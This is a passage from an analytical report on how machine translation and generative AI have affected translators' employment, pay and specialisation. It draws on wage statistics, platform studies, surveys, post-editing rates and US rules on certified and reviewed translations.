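| 25 percent earn less than | $32,020 | $46,530 | 45% |
| Median | $44,160 | $60,170 | 36% |
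| 25 percent earn more than | $62,170 | $80,830 | 30% |
| 10 percent earn more than | $88,010 | $103,660 | 18% |

Consumer prices rose by about 42 percent over the period. After inflation, pay therefore rose for the worst-paid employees, fell slightly at the median, and fell by about 17 percent at the threshold for the top tenth. The gain at the bottom suggests that the median for employees did not fall because of an influx of low-paid newcomers, which would have lowered pay at the bottom too.

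This is also the reverse of what we would expect if employees had moved into scarcer and better-paid work, because pay at the top should then have risen fastest. There are other possible explanations. Low pay rose quickly across the American economy in these years, the best-paid translators may have left to work for themselves, and some people who moved up may now have other job titles. A translator who becomes a localisation manager, for example, is no longer officially counted as a translator. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* reports fairly healthy employment in the language industry's technology jobs and a growing range of roles open to linguists.

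Pay by employer gives only slight support to the idea that higher-stakes work pays more. In May 2025, median pay was $63,000 in hospitals and $60,850 in professional and technical services, the category that includes translation agencies. Federal and other government offices paid more, at $74,320, but they provide only 5 percent of the jobs.

British courts, hospitals and police forces depend on interpreters in situations where a mistake could be serious. Yet Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral researcher, describes low pay, insecurity and shrinking bargaining power among interpreters who do this work through outsourcing companies. The people they interpret for bear most of the risk, but a public body chooses the contractor, so the risk raises the price only if that body is willing to pay for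 protection against mistakes.

Pym and Torres-Simón (2021), in *Is automation changing the translation profession?*, found that translators' pay already varied widely, and saw signs that the gap might grow in some parts of the market. They expected large language-service companies to adopt automated workflows faster than small firms and freelancers. The American figures show a narrower gap, but they come from an employer survey that covers only employees, so they would not show any widening gap between freelancers who have their own clients and those who depend on large agencies.

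Total spending also doesn't show what translators earned, because it includes what clients pay for software, project management and the agency's profit. Lee cites a CSA estimate that global revenue from language services grew by 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022. Frey, an Oxford economist, says the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, which is slower than inflation. Translators' income could have fallen in either case.

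### Comparing places by their use of Google Translate

National figures cannot show what would have happened without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. The number of translators and interpreters grew less in areas where people were more interested in Google Translate.

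A simple comparison could reverse cause and effect. People in a town with few translators might use an app because they cannot find anyone to hire. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use Translate but has no other connection to translators' jobs. This let them look only at the differences in use that came from that outside influence. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat a calculation where the technology should have had no effect. An apparent effect there would mean the method was picking up something else. The main result held in both checks.

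Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71 percent drop in translators' job growth. Frey puts this at about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. The official count of translators' jobs rose by 19,900 in that time, so on this estimate machine translation prevented more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. Frey's essay gives no corresponding figure for wages, although the study examined them.

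The estimate of 28,000 jobs is probably less certain than the direction of the effect. Adding it to the 2023 count gives 106,300 jobs, about a third more than the Bureau's 2017 forecast for 2026. Google Translate was already 11 years old in 2017, so the forecasters may have allowed for some of its effect, but perhaps not enough to explain the whole gap.

Another difficulty is that a company in Chicago can hire a translator in Ohio or Argentina, so when it switches to software, the job may disappear somewhere else. The comparison is therefore better at detecting the loss of local work, such as interpreting at a clinic or translating inside a company, and could miss much of the damage to freelancers who work over the internet.

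The study counts jobs without separating them by type of work, so its result would be the same whether software had taken over only cheap commercial texts or legal contracts as well. Its findings on language skills are slightly more relevant to the claim that translators moved upmarket. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that areas that used machine translation more had less demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in job advertisements. Frey adds that the decline was smaller in IT and engineering, where he thinks employers still value languages for complex conversations. However, this finding concerns IT and engineering staff who speak other languages, rather than translators who specialise in those fields.

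### What employers advertised for

Job advertisements can reveal changes in demand before they appear in employment figures. *Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examined online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Google introduced its neural translation system in the middle of that period, so any sudden collapse in hiring that followed should have shown up in the data.

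Lightcast, which supplied the data, reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals and that employers increasingly asked for AI skills. These findings fit a move towards working with software better than a move towards specialising in law or medicine.

The finding is compatible with Llanos-Paredes and Frey's. Vacancies can hold steady when trade and migration would otherwise have increased them, and their American study estimates that missing growth. The vacancy data also stop three years before ChatGPT's release and cover only employers who advertise jobs, whereas most European translators are freelancers who get their work through agencies.

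### Freelance platforms

Freelance platforms record each job's date, price and category, so researchers can see changes within weeks. They also attract many small, cheap jobs from clients who may never meet the translator. Their data is therefore useful for studying how machine translation affects low-paid work, but it is a poor source on certified or legal translation.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal's *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* uses transactions from one large platform to study the arrival of Google's neural translation system in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022. It separates regular translation from transcreation, in which the translator rewrites a text such as an advertising slogan so that it works in another culture. An earlier version, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, found that Google's system reduced the number of jobs across the market and for individual translators, with a larger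 effect on analytical work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that this research found a 13 to 20 percent fall in regular translation.

This is some evidence that harder work was safer, but the protection came from creativity, not from how serious an error would be. A contract or a drug leaflet must follow its original closely, so it belongs with regular translation, the more exposed category. Marketing translation is more creative, so this result suggests it was safer.

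Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied ChatGPT's effect on freelancers at another large platform. They paired translators with freelancers of similar experience, prices and ratings in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was of little use. They then compared how each group's work changed from May–October 2022 to January–October 2023. Like the eBay study, this is a difference-in-differences design, but it compares groups of freelancers instead of countries. The final sample had 2,276 freelancers.

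The researchers also ran the comparison in two other ways. One allowed each market to follow its own trend over time. The other compared translators with a group of construction designers, weighted so that the group matched the translators' earlier record.

| Method | Translation jobs taken | Earnings from translation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched construction designers | −9.0% | −29.7% |
| Matched, with separate trends | −6.2% | −24.2% |
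| Weighted comparison group | −5.4% | −15.5% |

Job losses grew during 2023, from about 7 percent in January to about 12 percent in September and October. Clients also filled about 18 percent fewer jobs in language tutoring and interpretation.

The percentages are less exact than they look. In 81 percent of the months in the wider data, a translator took no translation job. The study uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the calculation first adds some amount to every figure, and the choice of amount affects the result. The 29.7 percent figure is therefore evidence of a substantial loss, but it doesn't measure how much the typical translator's income fell.

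The choice of construction design as the comparison group also matters. By the same method, photographers' earnings on the platform more than doubled after ChatGPT, and marketing freelancers' earnings more than tripled. ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused those gains. More likely, construction designers had a bad year, which made other groups look better by comparison. If so, translators lost more than the estimates suggest, because they did worse than even this weak group.

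### When better software stops helping

Qiao and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the same technology first helps freelancers and then hurts them. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do and *c* the cost of doing a whole job without it, so that a job costs the freelancer (1 − *a*)*c*. The price that clients will pay depends on the strength of demand, *S*(*a*), which falls as more clients do the work with AI themselves. With *n* competing freelancers, and a number *b* for how quickly extra jobs push the price down, each one takes on

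*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)] jobs.

As the software improves, the freelancer's cost per job falls at a constant rate, but demand for the freelancer's work falls too. Suppose a job costs $100 in the freelancer's time and AI becomes able to do another 10 percent of it, which saves $10. The freelancer takes on more work and earns more if demand weakens by the equivalent of $4 a job, but loses work and income if it weakens by $15. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave faster and faster as the software improves, so once the drop in demand exceeds the saving, further improvements continue to hurt freelancers.

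They checked this against 13 freelance markets and two releases, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. There was no market where freelancers lost from the first release and gained from the second. Translators lost from both, although the extra loss after GPT-4 was small. The window was less than a year, so this is a weak test of a claim about decades.

The model treats all translators as identical, so none of them can move upmarket, but it is easy to extend to separate markets. Clients who need legal translations would give up human translators more slowly than clients who need product descriptions, so the legal market would reach its turning point later. Until then, legal translators would benefit from the software, and other translators would have a reason to join them. The faster the software improves, the less time they would have to recover the cost of retraining.

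### Whether experience or specialisation helped

Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators lost more work after ChatGPT than less experienced ones. Translators who had taken more than the median number of jobs on the platform before ChatGPT lost about 14 percent of their jobs, compared with about 4 percent for the others. Their earnings fell by 38 percent, compared with 21 percent for the others, though the evidence for this difference in earnings is weak. This is the opposite of what we would expect if translators with more to offer had found safer work.

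Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may be so good that experience no longer gives much advantage, or that experienced translators expected it to reduce their work and left. Under either explanation, some experienced translators could have moved upmarket. The data don't show whether a translator stopped taking platform jobs because a law firm now sends her regular work or because she left the profession. Translators who already took few jobs also had fewer to lose. The study measures experience by jobs on one platform, so a court translator with 20 years' practice who had just joined would rank as inexperienced.

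Other research has had similar results. Rajpal cites a study of several occupations exposed to generative AI, in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that demand for exposed work fell almost at once, while freelancers left slowly and in smaller numbers, so more of them competed for each remaining job. The monthly value of transactions was 31.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Specialists also face this competition if displaced generalists bid for their work.

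Job length is a better clue to whether machines took low-end work first. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), whose results *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises, found that demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms fell most sharply for short-term jobs. Longer projects held up better, which is consistent with machines taking the low end first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a team that includes Teutloff, estimated that overall demand for such easily replaced skills fell by 20 to 50 percent. But length is a poor guide to how much an error matters. A birth certificate for an immigration office is a very short job that often needs a certified translation, while a catalogue of 5,000 garden tools is a long job in which an error does little harm.

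The Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute uses to track projects on the main online freelancing platforms, shows the largest fall. According to the Financial Times, new translation projects fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The index has no comparison group, so this figure includes any general slump in online freelancing. It also covers a longer period than Qiao and colleagues' study, where losses were still growing at the end.

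None of these studies reports legal, medical or certified jobs separately, but a few individual histories touch on specialisation. *年轻译员的窄路* (roughly, "The narrow path of young translators"), published by the Chinese website Huxiu in 2026, describes four people, including Anna, who founded a translation company in 2017. She then charged 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end written work. General rates have since dropped to 150 to 200 yuan or less. The pandemic halved her company's yearly income of 700,000 to 800,000 yuan, and she concentrated on medical work. Income is now steady at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan.

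Of the four translators, Anna moved upmarket most successfully, but even she has not quite returned to her earlier income. Her rate rose for interpreting, from 3,500 yuan a day to as much as 8,000 for direct clients. Of the other three, one took a compliance job at a drug company and translates on the side, one treats translation as a second income, and one left for another kind of work. Four people cannot represent millions, but a national average would not show how much their paths differ. Clients now want translators with years of experience, and the low-paid jobs where young translators used to gain it have nearly disappeared.

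### What nobody has measured

The official data do not separate translators from interpreters, or legal translators from those who work on websites. They give pay only for employees, which leaves out the 28 percent of the occupation who are self-employed in the United States and most translators in Europe, who are freelancers. The platform studies cover freelancers but leave out what they earn from agencies and direct clients. A translator who loses $300 a month on a platform may also have gained or lost $1,000 in work for a hospital.

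Researchers also lack figures on the volume and price of high-stakes translation, so they cannot tell whether legal and medical work grew, held steady or shrank more slowly than other translation work. They also cannot tell whether working faster has left these translators better off.

A statistical office could answer most of these questions with tax records if it linked each person's income over 10 or 15 years to the type of client who paid it. The records would show how many of the people who translated general texts in 2015 now earn their living from law firms, hospitals and courts, how many have changed occupation, and what each group earns. The study would also have to include people who left the profession, because those who stayed are the ones who adapted successfully.

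## What translators report about their work and pay

Official pay data leave out most freelancers, but researchers can survey them about what they charge, whether they have lost clients and whether they plan to stay in the profession.

### What the surveys found

In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors about generative AI. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 787 people replied, and that 36 percent of the translators among them had already lost work to generative AI. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 43 percent of translators said AI had lowered their income. Some must therefore have earned less without losing work, presumably because rates fell.

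In Sweden, 36 percent of the translators who answered a survey by the trade union DIK said AI had made it harder to get work, and 46 percent said it was pushing down pay, according to Colliander. One in three had changed career or considered it. The British figure, also 36 percent, is for translators who reported losing work, not difficulty finding it.

The broadest survey is ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which associations of translators and translation companies run with universities and the European Commission. Most of the 654 freelancers who responded were European, and 77 percent worked full-time. More reported a drop in work in 2024 than a rise. Only 57 percent said they earned enough from freelancing, and 23 percent were considering giving it up.

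Translators in Quebec were at least as worried. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on a survey sent in late 2025 to the roughly 2,750 members of the province's professional association. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29 percent were thinking of it and 18 percent were undecided. About 92 percent of the respondents were certified translators and almost half had more than 20 years' experience, so certification and long experience had not made them feel safe.

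According to 樊, the Chinese industry survey described earlier also found that 99.1 percent of professional translators now work with machines. Among clients, 60 percent still needed written translation by humans and 73 percent needed in-person interpreting.

Translators often like the work even when they are unhappy with the pay. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), in *Love's labour's found?*, analysed answers that 216 British freelancers gave in October 2023. Most were dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, but a majority still found translation fulfilling. This may be one reason pay can fall a long way before translators leave, and why agencies can keep offering less.

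### Who answers and who does not

At most 6 percent of the people the Society of Authors invited replied to its survey, and those who had lost work to AI had more reason to reply. If 22 percent of translators had lost work and were twice as likely to reply as the others, the survey would show the published figure of 36 percent (0.44 ÷ 1.22). The true share could also be higher, since nobody knows how much more willing these translators were to reply, or whether some were too discouraged to do so.

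People who have already left translation rarely answer surveys of translators, which makes the results look better than they should. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, raise this possibility about their own survey and about the European one, where the number of freelancers who responded fell from 919 in 2024 to 654 in 2025. Some of those missing in 2025 may have left translation, while others may simply not have responded.

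French freelancers made up 152 of the 654 respondents in the European survey, so a bad year in France would have lowered the result for the whole continent. Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 survey by the European Language Council that gives a quite different impression of the European market. About 70 percent of its roughly 600 respondents said that their rates had held steady or risen.

Penet and colleagues chose part of their sample more carefully, inviting 1,100 members of one association at random. But those members decided whether to answer, so self-selection could still bias the results.

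Survey questions can also group small losses with large ones, so a translator who lost one small job and one who lost half her income both count as having "lost work". This makes the surveys more useful for comparing groups of respondents, or kinds of work, than for estimating how many translators AI has hurt.

### Post-editing rates and hourly pay

The strongest case for deskilling comes from interviews that the Financial Times published in 2026. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said that one large agency used to pay $5 per minute of video but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast (5 ÷ 1.5) to earn the same per hour. Another translator, who works between Spanish, English and Estonian, said that agencies in her field had halved their rates per word, so she would have to work twice as fast to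 earn the same.

Girletti and Lefer collected rates from a larger group, 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland, mostly in 2024. Belgian agencies paid an average of 10 euro cents per word for translation and 6 cents for post-editing. Post-editing therefore paid 60 percent of the translation rate, as assumed earlier, so a translator who works 66 percent faster when post-editing earns about the same per hour.

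The table applies the speed gains described earlier to the two deeper cuts: 45 percent in Merali's experiment, 66 percent on average at the company TranslateMedia, and 130 percent for its work from English into French.

| Post-editing rate | Speed needed to break even | Hourly pay if 45% faster | Hourly pay if 66% faster | Hourly pay if 130% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, $1.50 instead of $5 | 3.3 times | −56% | −50% | −31% |
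| Half the full word rate | 2 times | −27% | −17% | +15% |

Even the largest of these gains would not make up for the cut in subtitle rates. None of these studies tested subtitling, where large gains may be harder to achieve. Suppose a subtitler spends ten minutes on each minute of video and earns $30 an hour at the old rate. To earn the same at the new rate, she has to finish each minute of video in three minutes. Watching it once takes one of them, so she has to cut the time for everything else from nine minutes to two.

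The Belgian averages come from 90 people who gave a translation rate and 40 who gave a post-editing rate, so they do not show what happened to any one person's pay. They also leave out the discounts that agencies take for text their software recognises from earlier translations. Agencies took these discounts slightly more often on post-editing than on translation.

Post-editing does not always pay badly. Swiss freelancers who did it for direct clients, without an agency in between, charged about 94 francs an hour, compared with 90 francs for revising a human translation. The Swiss freelancers had 22 years' experience on average, compared with 16.5 in Belgium, and most of those who offered post-editing worked for direct clients, which few Belgians did. The software was much the same in both countries, so the gap in pay is probably due largely to bargaining power and the Swiss cost of living.

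Low pay also doesn't prove that post-editing takes less skill. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing was "two or three times harder than pure translation work" and paid half as much. He was describing thorough post-editing, in which the translator checks every sentence against the source. Translators who have to hurry to protect their hourly pay cannot check that carefully, and clients who can't read the source won't notice.

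The newspaper's interviewees also said that many experienced translators refuse post-editing, that less skilled people are replacing them, and that some companies have begun to drop human checking altogether. We would expect this from deskilling, but it rests on interviews, and the newspaper doesn't count the translators who left or their replacements. The evidence for the refusals is better. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 survey by the French translators' association in which 57 percent of respondents turned down post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid.

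Post-editing still makes up less than half of many translators' work. In a British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, it averaged 23.5 percent, though for almost one translator in five it was more than half. The companies in the European survey earned 27 percent of their revenue from post-editing, up 7 percentage points in a year, and 37 percent from ordinary human translation, which had also grown.

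### Specialists who kept their rates

The evidence for an upmarket shift also comes largely from individuals. 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), which contains the interviews with four Chinese translators mentioned earlier, describes a market that has split in two. Pan Ting, who translates patents, said that rates for specialised work had held steady while agencies offered as little as 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters for simple texts. In 2019, beginners were getting 80 to 120 yuan.

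Anna, whose company turned to medical work, has given up written translation for all but one or two high-end clients. She chose medicine because drug approvals, foreign inspections and medical conferences still need people. Xia Tian, who took the compliance job at a drug company, translates in his spare time and turns down work that pays less than 250 yuan per thousand characters. He earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from this spare-time work. Both deal directly with clients and get work through their reputations, so it is hard to tell how much their specialties protect them.

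Some of the Belgian and Swiss results also favour specialists, but Girletti and Lefer did not compare the incomes of specialists and generalists. At least 74 percent of respondents in each country specialised, most often in law or medicine. In Switzerland, 60 percent of freelancers were satisfied with their incomes, against 38 percent in Belgium, but Belgium had almost as many specialists.

Specialising has not protected every translator's pay. The translator who told the Financial Times that agencies had halved her rates works on legal, financial and academic texts, which are supposed to be safe specialisms. Her agencies presumably still need accurate translations, but they have the power to pay less for them.

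The European survey is the only one here that compares fields over time. Health care and government became the freelancers' largest sources of work, but the legal sector's share fell from 11 to 8 percent. Law and finance were among the sectors that did worst in 2024, while marketing, arts and culture, and education did better than average. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, the 2026 edition of the survey again found more work in entertainment, arts and culture.

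The survey supports the upmarket claim for medicine but contradicts it for law and finance. In several of the sectors that did well, an error is usually embarrassing rather than dangerous. This fits the freelance platform data described earlier, in which creative work held up better than regular translation.

The legal figures warrant caution. The 2025 survey added several new sectors, which would have reduced the old sectors' shares even if nobody's work had changed. That does not explain why legal work did badly, but "legal" here describes the client, so a drug company's contracts may count as health care. Some translation companies also said they expected more demand for sworn translation, a form of certified translation. A decline in work from law firms could therefore hide steady demand for certified documents.

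### Whether translators moved

In Quebec, specialising and further training were among the most common ways respondents said they were trying to sustain their careers, but more of them described themselves as generalists than chose any particular field. In the European survey, most freelancers planned to adapt by learning new skills, finding another main activity or looking for different clients.

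Earlier plans of this kind had little effect. In the 2024 survey, the share of freelancers planning to get more work from direct clients was 15 percentage points higher than the share planning to get less. A year later, direct clients' share of freelancers' work had risen only from 41 to 42 percent. The same thing had happened the previous year. Finding better clients takes time and contacts, and other translators are looking for them too.

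Even better-paying clients may not pay more than they used to. Girletti and Lefer compared their results with a 2018 survey of the Belgian market and found that the average rate from direct clients had fallen from 13 to 12 cents a word, before adjusting for inflation. Agencies' rates had stayed at about 10 cents. If translators were moving into scarcer and more valuable work, we might expect rates to rise first in the better-paid part of the market.

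ELIS Research also found that fewer freelancers than in 2024 did more than half of their work in one sector. An upmarket shift would produce the opposite, but this is weak evidence against one. Dividing work into more categories makes it less likely that any one exceeds half, and the 2024 and 2025 surveys reached different people.

Surveys that question a new group each time cannot show whether any translators moved into specialised work. Individual histories can, but even Anna's is a less clear example than it first appears. Her company already specialised in interpreting at medical and car-industry conferences before the pandemic, so she kept the stronger of two specialities and did not have to leave general work for a new one. Xia Tian did enter a specialised industry, but his main job there is no longer translation.

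### How people enter the profession

The Chinese interviews include pay figures for beginners' jobs, which have been disappearing. Tianyi, who trained as an interpreter, could earn up to 200 yuan an hour as a novice in 2019. Accompanying visitors at trade fairs, once a typical first job, now pays 300 to 500 yuan for a whole day. Tianyi has since moved to another field.

In Europe, the share of translation companies that take no interns rose from 25 to 35 percent in a year. Most of these companies said they lacked staff or were too small. The companies in the 2025 survey were smaller on average than those surveyed the year before, so part of the increase may come from the change in who answered. Undergraduate translation and interpreting programmes took in 13 percent fewer students on average, but master's programmes in translation did not shrink.

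Experienced translators may also be less willing to supervise trainees. Of the 48 people in the Quebec survey who could do so, 23 said that AI had made them less willing or unwilling, 18 had not changed their minds and 7 were more willing. The province's association requires a work placement in the degrees that lead to certification, so a shortage of supervisors would limit the number of new certified translators. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest government subsidies to encourage employers to take students.

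In the European survey, the share of the least experienced freelancers who thought their work had a long-term future fell from 69 to 41 percent in a year. This group was only about 20 people, or 3 percent of the freelancers, so a few answers could have changed the result a lot.

### Why Monterey is closing its translation programme

The best-known closure is at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, a graduate school of Middlebury College in Vermont. 樊 calls the institute the "Harvard" of translation and says many people blamed AI for its closure. Middlebury's president, Baucom, told the college in August 2025 that the trustees had approved his recommendation to end the institute's residential graduate programmes over the next two years (*Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*).

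He gave financial reasons for the closure. WAMC's *Middlebury College announces elimination of graduate programs at its Monterey California campus* (2025) quotes him as saying that enrolment had been falling for 15 years, and faster since the pandemic, in line with many other residential graduate programmes in the United States. According to The Middlebury Campus' *College to close MIIS by June 2027* (2025), the institute accounted for $8.7 million of the college's $14.1 million deficit. The closure covers all of the school's residential graduate programmes, not only translation, and Slator's *Middlebury University to Phase Out Graduate Programs in Monterey* notes that the decision was not a judgement on their quality.

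Fear of AI may still have kept some students away. In Marketplace's *Some schools shutter satellite campuses to cut costs* (2025), the institute's dean, Jeff Dayton-Johnson, said many potential students expected "these jobs" to become less plentiful. But the school also trains people for careers in international relations, and many graduates went to the State Department, which was cutting staff. So his remark does not show how many students were worried about translation jobs.

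Dayton-Johnson told Monterey County Weekly (2025) that the institute had been close to balancing its budget before Covid and never recovered. Its Chinese translation and interpreting programme was relying more on financial aid, and the share of its students on scholarships rose from 14 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2024. In January 2025, according to Monterey County Weekly, the school was still trying to raise money by moving upmarket, with plans for translation and interpreting courses for executives and diplomats. Seven months later, the trustees voted to close the graduate programmes. Soka University of America, also in California, will continue some of them from autumn 2027.

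## Rules that require a human translator, and what large institutions do

High-stakes work is safest where a rule keeps a person in the process, because the rule still applies when the software is so good that buyers would no longer pay for a check. But people who say the law requires a human translator may mean that a person must translate the text, review a machine's draft, or sign a statement that the translation is accurate.

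These duties protect very different amounts of work. The table estimates how long a person would spend on a 1,000-word document at the speeds Terribile reported: about 500 words an hour when translating from scratch, 66 percent more when post-editing, and at most 9,900 for a very fast reader who reads both texts once and changes nothing.

| Duty | What the person does | Time for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
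| Translate | Writes the translation from scratch | 2 hours |
| Review | Checks and corrects a machine's draft | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Sign | Reads both texts once | 6 minutes |
| Sign | Reads nothing | Less than a minute |

Even a duty to translate protects the full two hours of work only if the translator does not privately start from a machine's draft, and clients can rarely detect this. The fee also need not match the time spent. Clients may pay well for a signature because the signer is responsible for mistakes, especially if few people have the right to sign. If anyone can sign, competition should push the fee down towards the price of a few minutes' work.

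### Certified translations for US immigration

The American rule on immigration papers, the usual example of protected work, reserves only the translator's signature for a human. Anyone who sends a foreign-language document to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) must include a full English translation, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English. The rule was in force in August 2026, according to *Applying for Benefits, Surety Bonds, Fees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

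The rule does not require any qualification or restrict the use of software. According to MIT's visa advice page *Translations*, applicants can hire a professional, ask a friend, or translate the document themselves if someone else who understands both versions certifies it. On that reading, a bilingual relative could translate a birth certificate with a free chatbot, check the result and certify it.

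Immigration courts have had a similar rule since 1994. Under the wording in force in June 2026, given in eCFR's *Translation of documents*, the translator must sign a legible statement that they are competent and have translated the document as accurately as they can. Here too, the translator need not be a professional.

Applicants still have reasons to pay a professional translator. When they sign their application, they certify under penalty of perjury that all the evidence with it is true and correct, including an English translation that they may not be able to read. USCIS generally keeps its fee whatever the outcome. If required evidence is missing, it can deny the application or give the applicant at most 12 weeks to supply it. An agency's fee for a one-page certificate may seem small compared with these risks, which could explain why Protranslate's certified orders were holding up.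 But that demand depends on applicants' caution, and it could shrink without any change in the law if they came to trust a chatbot to translate and a relative to certify the result.

### Limits on who may sign

Some authorities ask for credentials. A form from Dakota County, Minnesota, requires translators to declare that they are not related by blood or marriage to the subject of the document, and to choose a qualification from a list that includes accreditation by the American Translators Association and certification by a court.

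Spain and Germany have sworn translators, whom the state authorises to certify translations for official use. Spain's foreign ministry grants the title, and in Germany the authorities of each federal state are responsible.

Allowing only sworn translators to sign certified translations keeps others out of the market, but it does not preserve the amount of work. Suppose a country's sworn translators receive 100 documents of 1,000 words each day. At two hours per document, that is full-time work for 25 people. If they start from machine drafts and need 72 minutes per document, 15 people are enough. A lower price leads few people to order more certified documents, so the other ten would probably need different work. The remaining 15 could do quite well, since nobody without the title can undercut them. Accounting clerks had the same outcome in Autor and Thompson's research, with fewer jobs and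 better pay.

### The hospital rule on reviewing machine translations

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This requirement clearly covers consent forms but probably not notices of visiting hours.

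The reviewer has to meet a higher standard than the person who signs an immigration document. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that a qualified translator must be proficient in both languages, translate specialised terms without changing, omitting or adding anything, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. A hospital cannot simply rely on an employee who claims to be proficient, according to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, an article by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

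The regulation does not specify how thorough the review must be. A careful reviewer might spend over an hour on 1,000 words and a careless one a few minutes, and a hospital that wants to save money will prefer a review closer to a few minutes. Careful reviewers also miss errors. In Sarti and colleagues' trial, unaided professionals left more than half of the planted errors uncorrected.

The timing is also flexible. McDermott Will & Emery report that the health department wants translators to review critical documents "as soon as practicable", which seems to let a hospital hand out the unreviewed version first if it cannot wait. Becker's Hospital Review, in an article about a US civil rights report on language access, recommends that a second translator or another knowledgeable reader check consent forms, discharge instructions and similar texts. This would protect more work than the regulation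 does, but hospitals don't have to do it.

For conversations, the regulation goes further and requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, an untrained adult may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives to confirm or add to what was said. A hospital can't substitute a quick review afterwards for the interpreter, so the rule protects the interpreter's whole job.

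Hospitals usually pay for this themselves. Youdelman and de Kervor note that Medicare and most private insurers do not reimburse language services, while 18 states reimburse them in parts of their public insurance for people on low incomes. Lawsuits give hospitals some reason to spend the money. The National Health Law Program, which published Youdelman and de Kervor's guide, commissioned a study that found 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 involving serious language barriers. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters. The 35 cases cost over $5 million in total, an average of at least $143,000 each. But if the study found most such cases, they cost only about $1 million a year nationwide, which is too little to change how hospitals behave.

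The financial case is stronger in a 2017 study, which found that easier access to interpreters during hospital stays reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,404 a month per hospital, after the cost of the interpreters. The result is about bedside conversations, so it does not show that reviewing a translated leaflet would pay for itself.

### How US policy has changed since 2025

The regulation remains in force despite several changes in American policy, although officials may now enforce it less strictly. In March 2025, President Trump made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order that had required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. According to *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF, Trump's order applies only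 to federal agencies. Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money must still follow Section 1557.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for the language rules.

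On July 23, 2026, HHS made a change that is more worrying for translators. It ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law that covers anyone who receives federal funds. Under disparate impact, a policy can count as discrimination because it harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. HHS now requires evidence of intent.

The July change applies to the Title VI regulations, and the Section 1557 review clause is in a separate set of rules. If officials applied the same test to Section 1557, they would find it hard to punish a hospital for using raw machine translation, because such a hospital usually wants to save money and seldom intends to discriminate. KFF had already warned in 2025 that narrower enforcement could weaken protection for the 27 million people in the United States with limited English. Several states, including New York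 and California, have their own language-access laws, which federal policy does not remove.

Federal agencies have much more freedom than hospitals. In the Justice Department's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General encouraged agencies to consider offering some services only in English, where the law allows, and using "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to cut costs. She also told them to note on any translation they still publish that the English version is authoritative.

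Translators could lose work under each of these instructions. An agency that stops publishing in Spanish needs nobody to translate or review Spanish text, so even a strict review rule would not help translators. The note also gives an agency less reason to care about accuracy, because the agency can point to the English version if the translation is wrong.

### Courts and the Wisconsin bills

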